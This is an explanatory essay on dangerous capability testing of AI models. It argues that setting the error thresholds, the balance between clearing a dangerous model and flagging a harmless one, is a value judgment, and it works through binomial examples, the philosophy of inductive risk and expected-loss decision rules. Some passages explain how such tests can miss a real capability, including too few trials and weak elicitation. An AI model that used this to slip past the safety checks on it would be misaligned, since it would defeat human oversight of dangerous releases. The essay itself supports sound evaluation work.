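# Choosing error thresholds in dangerous capability testing as a value judgment

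## What a dangerous capability test decides, and how it can be wrong

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a powerful model, and sometimes while training it. The results may lead a developer to clear a model that is dangerous or flag one that is not, and someone has to decide how much of each error to accept. Philosophers of science discuss such decisions as problems of inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

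*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer acts, for example by holding back the release. If the evaluators cannot get the model to perform well, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release.

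Inferring from a test score that a model could help someone cause harm goes beyond what the test measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Its score on that task is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Results can also differ widely within the same field, as they do in tests of uplift, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Musheno, 2026) cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed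 the multi-stage work itself.

The verdict of a dangerous capability test affects which safeguards a developer applies. In biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. At the lower level, Anthropic maintains automated filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls and security measures. At the higher level, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and it recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that would hold even against well-resourced teams. Anthropic placed its model Mythos 5 above the lower level and below the higher one.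 It called the verdict on the higher level "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later version, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher level. It also notes that the verdict depended heavily on tests that may have involved fewer than ten human experts.

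In the cyber example, OpenAI's verdict on a model called Astra delayed its release and changed the terms but did not prevent it. In early August 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the level it calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Further evidence came from expert-led tests, in which Astra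 broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system by chaining together flaws it had found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days after that, the company released Astra with stronger protections and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the earlier announcement explain.

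OpenAI also warned users that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If the verdict had been mistaken, the checks would have burdened the company and those defenders needlessly. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) adds that if tests are too strict, people may gradually stop trusting them and then ignore a real danger. With the opposite mistake, a dangerous model reaches the public without the safeguards it needs.

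### Three things called "the threshold"

People who discuss these tests use the word "threshold" for at least three quantities. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It describes the model and would exist even if nobody ran a test. The pass mark is the test score that evaluators take as a sign that the model has reached the capability threshold. The error tolerance is how high a probability of a wrong verdict the decision-maker accepts.

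Gekker and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between a capability threshold and an error tolerance. A decision-maker worries that software developers at a power company or other critical infrastructure could use an AI model to attack it from inside. One possible capability threshold is that the model writes code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10 percent of attempts. This threshold is unusually precise, but it doesn't settle how many successes in a test of, say, 50 attempts should count as a sign of danger. With the obvious cutoff of five (10 percent of 50), a model whose true success rate is exactly 10 percent will score below the cutoff in 43 percent of such tests by chance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the error tolerance, which the 10 percent threshold doesn't specify.

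Published frameworks can state a capability threshold in words without giving figures for the pass mark or the acceptable error rates. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI also sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but the sections on thresholds and measurement contain no figures for them. It aims for tests with "high precision and high recall" but gives no number for either. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are true. An internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs the scores with other evidence before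 recommending what to do, so a score above the pass mark does not settle the verdict by itself.

### Misses and false alarms

A model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and the verdict can be right or wrong either way, which gives four cases.

| | Verdict: dangerous | Verdict: not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the capability** | Correct: the developer adds safeguards or delays | Miss: a dangerous model goes out without the safeguards it needs |
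| **The model lacks the capability** | False alarm: the developer pays for safeguards or delay without need | Correct: the release goes ahead |

Chance alone can produce both errors, and the pass mark controls how often each occurs. In the infrastructure example, suppose that a dangerous model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and a harmless one in 2 percent, and that the result of one attempt does not affect any other. The number of successes in *n* attempts then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* successes is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the model's true success rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The chance of a miss is the sum of these probabilities for every score below the pass mark, with *p* at 10 percent, and the chance of a false alarm is the sum for every score at or above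 it, with *p* at 2 percent.

| Attempts | Pass mark (successes) | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3.4% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 3 | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.4% | 5.1% |

On the same test with 50 attempts, moving the pass mark in either direction makes one error rarer and the other more common. A cautious evaluator who sets the mark at two will catch nearly all dangerous models but also flag about a quarter of the harmless ones. Running 100 attempts with a mark of five makes both errors rarer than running 50 with a mark of either two or three.

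The harmless model in the example is far below the 10 percent threshold, which makes it easier to distinguish from a dangerous one. A model that succeeds in 9 percent of attempts is also below the threshold, but a test of this size will flag it nearly as often as a dangerous model. Errors can also arise from causes other than chance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who fail to draw out a model's full ability can wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability.

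Statisticians describe the same trade-off in other terms. They begin with a default hypothesis, which they call the null hypothesis, that stands unless the evidence overturns it. The significance level is the accepted probability of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. If the default is that the model is harmless, the second row of the table has a significance level of 7.8 percent. Its power to detect a model with a 10 percent success rate is 88.8 percent, or 100 percent minus the chance of a miss.

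*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that trials measuring harmful uplift have at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, at a significance level of 5 percent. It gives a fivefold improvement in people's performance as an example of such an effect. In the infrastructure test, no pass mark meets that standard with 50 attempts, because any mark low enough to give 95 percent power produces far too many false alarms. With 100 attempts, a mark of five very nearly meets it, with 97.6 percent power and a significance level of 5.1 percent.

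These terms swap when the default hypothesis is reversed. Suppose the default is that the model is dangerous, so the test has to show that it is harmless. The 50 attempts and the pass mark of three stay the same, but the significance level is now 11.2 percent and the power is 92.2 percent, because wrongly rejecting the default now means clearing a dangerous model.

Papers label the two errors in opposite ways. Vaccaro and colleagues use "false-negative" for overlooking a dangerous model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on testing language models with unreliable automated judges, takes "unsafe" as the default, so certifying an unsafe model is a Type I error, which textbooks also call a false positive. Its method keeps the probability of that error below 5 percent. The same paper also uses "false positive rate" for the automated judge's mistakes. A reader who learns only that a safety test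 has a 5 percent false positive rate therefore cannot tell whether it clears one dangerous model in twenty or flags one harmless model in twenty. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this problem because their meanings don't depend on the choice of default, which is itself disputed. A miss is a verdict that clears a dangerous model, and a false alarm is a verdict that flags a harmless one.

### No success in 520 trials

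Suppose a developer decides to classify a model as dangerous if it succeeds even once at a harmful task. The model fails in all 520 independent trials, so the developer classifies it as not dangerous. The number of trials comes from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and is the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of prompts for testing whether models produce harmful output. Treating the trials as independent is a simplification, since people who write such sets tend to produce many prompts from a few templates.

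A test with no successes in 520 trials may have missed a real capability. A model with true success rate *p* fails all 520 trials with probability (1 − *p*)^520. Kaur calculates that a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would do so only 0.5 percent of the time. The figure is 59.4 percent for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and 94.9 percent for one that succeeds once in 10,000. The result is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of one in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. It places an upper bound on the true rate, but that bound is above zero.

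A test's statistical power also depends on the question. Kaur finds that when one model produces harm 1 percent of the time and another half as often, testing each on 520 prompts gives only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same number of prompts can be enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1 percent, which is an easier task.

The developer in the example has so far chosen a number of trials and a pass mark. It has not said what success rate would make the model dangerous, or how large a chance of a miss it would accept.

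## The argument that choosing an error rate is a value judgment

A developer can calculate how often a test will clear a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but the calculation can't show whether that is too often. Philosophers of science have debated what could show it since the 1940s, mostly with examples from medicine, manufacturing and pollution. The best-known argument is only six pages long. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that scientists make ethical judgments as scientists (the "qua" of the title), and not only as citizens or employees. The argument has four steps:

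1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, in the ethical sense, a mistake would be.

Rudner illustrates the last step with two hypotheses from quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough to detonate it.

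Earlier writers had reached the same conclusion by arguments that Rudner thought too weak. They pointed out that people express values when they choose to do science or to study one problem over another, and that scientists have human biases. Opponents could answer that such choices come before the research, and that a good scientist tries to keep bias out. The decision to accept a hypothesis is harder to dismiss because it is part of the research itself.

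In a statistical test, this decision includes choosing a significance level. Rudner quotes the statistician A. C. Rosander, who listed 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3 percent as the usual levels and wrote that there was "nothing sacred" about them. Rudner takes the 5 percent level to mean that the scientist will be wrong one time in twenty over the long run. That isn't quite right, because the 5 percent applies only when the default hypothesis is true. The share of all verdicts that are wrong can be much higher or lower.

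Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the statisticians who built the theory of testing around two kinds of error, had already left room for values in it. MacGillivray (2019), who criticizes Rudner's argument in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, calls it more or less a restatement of their view. On that view, a test helps someone choose whether to treat a hypothesis as true, and the choice depends partly on the consequences of error. In his 1950 textbook, which Rudner also quotes, Neyman calls it "a subjective matter" which of the two errors is more important to avoid. The mathematics shows what error rates a test can achieve. In the infrastructure example, lowering the pass mark from three to two made misses rarer and false alarms more common, and the theory doesn't determine which mark is better. Pearson, though, may not have thought of every test as a decision about how to act.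 Mayo (1992) argues that he rejected the philosophy others later attached to the theory.

The term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it in 1965. According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), Hempel denied that value judgments could count as evidence. How terrible a catastrophe would be, for example, is not evidence that a model could cause one. But a rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes, two correct and two mistaken, and Hempel held that we cannot judge the rule adequate without first saying how good or bad each outcome would be.

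### Choices made before the verdict

Rudner and Hempel focused on the value judgment a scientist makes when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas extends the argument to earlier points in a study, since researchers can also be wrong when they choose a method, classify data or interpret results. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats. Regulators used these studies to set limits on human exposure.

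The researchers had to choose a significance level for comparing dosed rats with undosed ones. A strict level makes them more likely to miss a real effect, which leads to weak regulation and harms public health. A lax level makes them more likely to report an effect that isn't there, which leads to needless costs for industry. Using more animals would make both errors rarer, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

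Researchers also had to classify what they saw under the microscope. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumors each time. For the 1990 count, a contractor working for the paper industry assembled seven pathologists, who could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

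A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, while one who calls them all malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. The usual remedy is to hide which animals received the chemical, so that any tendency to be strict or lenient affects both groups alike. This could not fully work here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could recognize those slides, and most of the borderline growths were on them.

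Finally, someone had to interpret the results at the lowest dose, where the rats did not have significantly more tumors than undosed rats. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold dose, or that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate. A rise of that size would matter a great deal across a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

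People who design capability tests face similar choices. They must decide what counts as success, such as whether code has to do damage or only spread through a network. They must also grade borderline answers, such as a laboratory protocol with one faulty step that a competent reader might notice and fix. Finally, they must interpret a run of failures, which could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it succeeds too rarely for the test to detect, or that the evaluators did not draw the ability out.

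Changing how evaluators grade borderline attempts can shift the error rates as much as changing the pass mark. In the test with 50 attempts and a pass mark of three, suppose that one in five of each model's successes is borderline, and that these attempts would do real harm outside the test, though the evaluators can't know this. If the evaluators count them as successes, the chance of a miss stays at 11.2 percent and the chance of a false alarm at 7.8 percent. If they count them as failures, the recorded success rate drops from 10 to 8 percent for the dangerous model and from 2 to 1.6 percent for the harmless one. The chance of a miss then doubles to 22.6 percent and the chance of a false alarm falls to 4.6 percent, a change that a reader who knew only the pass mark would not see.

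Douglas limits the role of values. The consequences of an error can affect how much evidence a researcher demands, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it. An evaluator may therefore grade borderline answers as successes because missing a dangerous capability would be worse than a false alarm, but the company's wish to release the model is not a reason to grade them as failures. Douglas also accepts that values have no role where the chance of error is negligible or where a mistake would affect nobody outside the field.

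### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

Within three years, Jeffrey (1956) objected to the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, he agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He argues that their job is to state how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and leave others to act on that probability.

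In Jeffrey's example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate children. The hypothesis doesn't specify a use, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will serve one of them badly. The strictest standard would be too strict for every use with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the veterinarian and the physician can each decide whether to use the batch.

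Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that Rudner's point was among the most serious difficulties for his own view. Later defenders of Rudner extended his argument into a regress, in which a scientist who is unsure of a probability estimate must estimate how probable that estimate is, then do the same for the new estimate, and so on.

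The regress is less serious than it looks. MacGillivray points out that uncertainty about a probability can be incorporated into the probability. An analyst who thinks the chance of danger is equally likely to be 10 percent or 30 percent can use 20 percent, and can separately tell the decision-maker how much new data might change that figure. People also routinely act on estimates without first accepting a further claim about how good the estimates are. Jeffrey seems to have been right on this narrow point.

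A better reply is that analysts make choices in arriving at a probability. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, note that an analyst may investigate more or fewer possible sources of error before stating a probability, and may state it more or less precisely. Each choice has advantages and disadvantages. Two careful analysts could report different probabilities from the same test because one spent another month looking for flaws in it.

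Jeffrey's proposal is also hard to apply in capability testing, because a test result does not by itself give the probability that a model is dangerous. As Jeffrey notes, working out the probability of a hypothesis from a sample generally requires a probability for that hypothesis before anyone sees the sample. For a new kind of AI model, experts may disagree widely about that starting probability. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting something more modest, such as the number of successes and how often models with various true success rates would produce that number. The decision-maker then has to work out how likely the model is to be dangerous.

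Other defenders of value-free science propose that researchers weaken their claims until the evidence puts them beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers can do this by giving a range or stating their assumptions, and need not use probabilities. If a model failed all 520 trials, an evaluator would report that, assuming the trials were independent, the model very probably succeeds less than once in 100 attempts, rather than that it lacks the capability. Almost anyone could accept this weaker claim without making a value judgment.

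But the hedged claim is safer only because it tells the developer less. Hicks and colleagues describe a constant tension between being informative and avoiding error. If the danger begins at one success in 10,000 attempts, the report about 520 trials is almost useless to the developer, however well supported it is. Someone has to decide how far to hedge. Someone also has to choose the standard of "reasonable doubt", and courts that use it do so partly because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one.

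Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty but defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. These advisers must report their results in a usable form, which may be much coarser than their own uncertainty. Suppose an adviser must rate a risk as low, medium or high and privately places it near the border between low and medium. Either rating misstates the adviser's view, and choosing between them means considering which misunderstanding would do more harm. Steele also argues that a public report has to take some definite form, even though an adviser can keep a vague or shifting opinion in private.

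A capability verdict is coarse advice because, under the frameworks described earlier, a model either has or has not reached a level, and safeguards depend on the answer. The developer has said in advance what will follow from accepting that a model has reached a level, so the case is more like quality control than physics. This weakens Jeffrey's objection that nobody knows what a hypothesis will be used for.

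Still, one verdict can serve several purposes, as with the vaccine. A developer may use the same test to decide whether staff can work with the model on ordinary company systems, whether to offer it to selected customers and whether to release it to everyone. A chance of danger that is tolerable inside a secured laboratory may be far too high for a public release. A report of the scores and their error rates would therefore be more useful to such a developer than a single yes or no, though the developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept in each case.

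### Believing a hypothesis and acting on it

Even if evaluators do accept or reject hypotheses, it may not follow that the standard of evidence depends on the practical harm of a mistake. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), the philosopher Isaac Levi objected to the assumption that accepting a hypothesis is the same as acting on it. He separated deciding what to believe from deciding what to do, and argued that only the second requires a view of practical consequences. A scientist deciding what to believe is seeking the truth, and the significance level expresses how cautious the scientist is in doing so. If the result is not significant, the scientist can suspend judgment instead of accepting the default hypothesis, and someone who suspends judgment has not made a mistake.

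Before physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, they required a signal so strong that background events alone would produce it less than once in three million times. The standard was this strict because they were searching in many places at once, which makes a chance signal more likely somewhere, and because their statistical models could have been slightly wrong. A false discovery would also have misdirected later research. None of these reasons depends on a judgment about public health or income.

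Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds without being arbitrary, and that practical decisions have separate standards. They also point out that a significance test usually settles only whether a pattern in the data is real, and that researchers need other kinds of evidence before they accept a broader theory. Likewise, evaluators need more than a capability test score to conclude that a model is dangerous.

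Levi's distinction is sound, and OpenAI illustrated it when it paused some internal work on Astra while still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level. But the process still involved values, because the evidence at that point did not settle what to do, and the company had to judge that wrongly continuing would be worse than wrongly pausing.

A standard of evidence that suits deciding what to believe can be wrong for deciding whether to release a model. A researcher who wants to avoid false discoveries will start from the hypothesis that the model is harmless and demand strong evidence against it. In the test with 50 attempts, they might set the pass mark at five, which makes false alarms very rare but misses common. This does no harm as long as everyone treats a score below five as leaving the question open. But if a developer takes a low score as a sign that the model is probably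 safe to release, the same pass mark gives a dangerous model a 43 percent chance of being cleared.

### Leaving the values to a separate analysis

MacGillivray thinks the debate uses the wrong picture of how people manage risk. Philosophers ask whether a chemical is carcinogenic, yes or no, and what significance level to use, while regulators mostly need to know how large a risk is and what would happen under each possible policy. An older American law, the Delaney Clause, did rely on yes-or-no verdicts, barring any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. It became unworkable when chemists found far more carcinogens in food than anyone had expected, some much more potent than others.

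The alternative is to separate estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it. Risk assessors estimate the size of the risk as accurately as they can and describe their uncertainty, without leaning toward caution or leniency. A decision analysis then lists the available actions, estimates the consequences of each and states openly how much each consequence matters. If assessors have already shaded their estimate toward caution, the decision-maker may unknowingly allow for the same danger twice.

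MacGillivray also criticizes treating a false alarm as merely a cost to industry. Needless regulation can divert public money from better uses, and one safety measure can create another risk. The harm from an error therefore depends on the action it leads to. In capability testing, a needless delay to a model would burden different people than a needless filter on it, so nobody can weigh a false alarm without knowing which would follow.

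Another statistical objection is that significance tests measure only random error, while poor measurements and bias matter more in many risk assessments. An evaluator who worries about choosing between error rates of 5 and 1 percent may be ignoring a much larger chance that the tasks in the test measure the wrong thing. MacGillivray recommends formal methods that vary the assumptions and show how the results change, including reporting the results for every reasonable way of processing the data.

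Hicks and colleagues agree that philosophers have used an oversimplified picture of regulation, though they think it served mainly to explain the argument. Their main reply is that formal methods still require choices. An analyst who uses several models instead of one must still decide which models to use and how many. Someone must also decide which data are reliable enough to include. A rule that admits only the best data avoids some errors but throws away useful information, and no formula gives the one correct balance. MacGillivray concedes that analysts can rarely describe every uncertainty formally, and that a full analysis can take too much time and money.

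The two papers are closer to agreement on the role of institutions. MacGillivray notes that assessors often have little freedom because laws or official guidance specify which significance level to use and how to weigh different kinds of evidence. He writes that any duty to consider the consequences of error would then fall on the institutions that write the rules, and he calls this "a more sensible argument" than placing the duty on individual analysts. Hicks and colleagues compare the problem with informed consent in medical research. Consent is often hard to get right, but universities and governments responded with training, guidelines and review boards rather than concluding that researchers could do without it. An evaluation team could likewise write its rule for borderline answers before the test begins and give reasons that others can examine.

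Critics of the separation between belief and values have not shown that value-free research is impossible or not worth attempting, as they have sometimes suggested. An analyst who can't remove every value-laden choice can still remove many of them and disclose others. Insisting that scientists must give verdicts because people will act on their reports is also a poor reply to Jeffrey, since a scientist can take responsibility for those actions by stating the trade-off. For example, an evaluator could tell a developer to treat the model as dangerous if the developer considers a miss more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That statement depends on evidence about the model and leaves the comparison of harms to the developer.

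### Values in the decision and in the measurement

The debate mixes two claims that need different support. The weaker claim is that deciding whether to release a model or add safeguards requires judging how bad each error would be. The stronger claim is that evaluators also need to make such judgments to carry out the measurement itself.

None of the objections defeats the modest conclusion, and the main critics more or less assume it. Jeffrey expects the physician and the veterinarian to apply their own values to the probability they receive. Levi objects only to letting practical consequences affect decisions about what to believe. MacGillivray wants the values written down in a decision analysis. The modest conclusion is enough to make the error tolerance a value judgment when a test's result triggers safeguards. Someone has to judge how bad each kind of error would be before decision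 theory can be used to set a threshold. A developer that uses a 5 percent significance level out of habit has accepted some balance between misses and false alarms, even if nobody there has thought about it. Rudner objected to such unexamined choices and proposed that objectivity should include being precise about the value judgments in a piece of research.

The strong conclusion holds for some parts of a capability test but not others. Once the evaluators have fixed the tasks and the grading rule, counting successes doesn't require value judgments, and two evaluators who disagree about AI risk should get the same number. If some answers are borderline, they can publish two scores, one counting those answers as successes and the other counting them as failures. If both scores fall on the same side of the pass mark, the grading of borderline answers doesn't affect the verdict. Otherwise, the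 decision-maker can see that it does and choose.

Other choices are much harder to hand over to the decision-maker. Evaluators can't build every possible task, and readers of their report can't find out what the missing tasks would have shown. Evaluators also have to stop trying to improve the model's performance at some point. A team that stops after two weeks has accepted some chance that a third week would have revealed a dangerous ability, in exchange for a cheaper test and an earlier release. It could adopt a technical rule and stop when further effort no longer raises the score, but it would have to decide how many failed attempts are enough, which again means deciding how much risk of missing an ability to accept. Listing everything the team tried helps the decision-maker but can't show what more effort would have found.

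Evaluators do not have to rely on their own values when choosing an error rate. Whoever is responsible for the decision can tell them beforehand what chance of a miss is acceptable and how much delay is worth accepting to reduce it. The evaluators can then design the test to that specification, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry a load that someone else has chosen. Who should write the specification is a separate and more political question. Without one, the evaluators have to make these choices themselves, and the decision-maker receives a score that already reflects them.

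## How the costs of error fix a threshold

Someone who has judged how bad each error would be still has to turn that judgment into an instruction evaluators can follow. Decision theory offers a way to do this by comparing expected losses. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible bad outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Kaur applies this long-established method to tests of AI models.

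### Deriving the release rule

Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and the model is either dangerous or acceptable. Releasing a dangerous model (a miss) costs *M*, and holding back an acceptable one (a false alarm) costs *F*. These costs can include deaths and lost benefits as well as money, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the developer thinks after the test that the model is dangerous with probability *P*, the expected losses are:

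- *P* × *M* for releasing the model
- (1 − *P*) × *F* for holding it back

Releasing the model is at least as good as not releasing it when *P* × *M* ≤ (1 − *P*) × *F*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *P*) × *M* gives *P*/(1 − *P*) ≤ *F*/*M*. The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous. The right side is 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss ratio, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The developer should therefore release the model only if the odds of danger are at most 1/*L*. With *L* = 10, the highest acceptable probability of danger is 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. With *L* = 100, it is 1 in 101, just under 1 percent.

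By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after the test equal the prior odds, *O*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the developer's estimate before seeing the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A reassuring result has a ratio below 1. A result can justify release only if its ratio is at most 1/(*L* × *O*).

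### Two people with the same data

In the earlier example, a model failed all 520 trials. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the developer has to choose one success rate to represent "dangerous" and another to represent "acceptable". Kaur uses 1 percent for dangerous and 0.5 percent for acceptable. A model with a 1 percent success rate fails all 520 trials with probability 0.99^520, or 0.54 percent. For a model with a 0.5 percent success rate, the probability is 0.995^520, or 7.4 percent. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or about 0.073.

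Two people start from even odds, so *O* = 1. After the test, they agree that the odds of danger are 0.073, a probability of 6.8 percent. One has a loss ratio of 10 and releases the model, because 0.073 is below 0.1. The other has a loss ratio of 100 and holds it back, because 0.073 is above 0.01. Neither has misread the data. Anyone who starts from even odds should release the model if their loss ratio is below 13.7 and hold it back if it is higher.

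The same calculation gives a pass mark for each loss ratio. These are the marks that minimize expected loss from even prior odds:

| Loss ratio | Pass mark (successes in 520) | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 23.7% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 10.8% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.4% | 73.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5% | 92.6% |
| 100 | None: hold back at any score | 0% | 100% |

With a loss ratio of 10, a single success is enough to stop the release. A dangerous model would average about five successes in 520 trials, so one success is still evidence that the model is acceptable (the likelihood ratio is 0.15), but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify release. A person with a loss ratio of 100 could have worked out beforehand that the test would be a waste of money, because no score could change the decision. Kaur calculates that they would need 915 trials without a success.

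Changing the prior odds can reverse either decision. If both people had started with a 10 percent probability of danger, the clean result would have lowered it to 0.8 percent, and both would have released the model. If they had started at 75 percent, the same result would have lowered it only to 18 percent, and neither would have released it. Because the rule uses only the product of *L* and *O*, an outsider who sees a developer release a model after a given result can't tell whether the developer thought danger was unlikely or was not very worried about a miss.

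### Facts and values in the inputs

How often a model succeeds at a task and what the prior odds are are both empirical questions. A developer might base the prior odds on earlier models and on how much more capable the new one seems. How to weigh a death against a delay in useful research is a question of values, and so is whether it matters who bears each loss. A false alarm costs the developer revenue, while an attack would mostly harm people with no stake in the company. A developer that counts only its own losses may get a much lower loss ratio than one that counts everyone's.

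The loss ratio depends on factual estimates as well as values. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths, and that holding back an acceptable model would delay medical research and cause one death. Someone who counts all these deaths equally has a loss ratio of 10. Someone who thinks it ten times worse to contribute to a killing than to delay a cure has a loss ratio of 100. So does someone who counts all deaths equally but puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10. Better evidence about attacks might change this last person's ratio, but it wouldn't settle the moral disagreement between the first two. If a developer publishes only the number 100, its critics can't tell whether they disagree with it about facts or values.

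Adding up different kinds of harm also mixes estimation with value judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists economic damage from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, erosion of trust and violations of rights among the risks of advanced AI, and notes that some of these can be quantified much better than others. To express the harm from a miss as a single figure, someone has to decide how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others.

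Even the success rates are not purely empirical. Kaur points out that they depend on the prompts and the grading rule as well as the model. Choosing 1 percent as the rate that makes a model dangerous is also partly a judgment about harm. A 1 percent success rate at writing scam emails might be tolerable, but the same rate at designing a pathogen would not be.

### Conventional levels and drug approval

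Most researchers who run significance tests don't calculate a loss ratio. They use a conventional level, usually 5 percent. US drug trials usually split that 5 percent equally between falsely finding a benefit and falsely finding a harm, so an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace the conventional figures to manufacturing and ask whether they suit medicine. They calculate which levels would minimize the expected harm to patients for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

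Their model covers two errors: approving a drug that has side effects and no benefit, and rejecting one that works. They rated the harm from each on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using national data on deaths and disability. Side effects count as 0.07 per patient for every drug. Rejecting a working drug does as much harm as the disease, from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They multiplied these figures by the number of patients, added the harm done while a trial is running, and assumed even odds that the drug works. Then they looked for the combination of trial size and significance level with the lowest expected harm.

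| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Optimal significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
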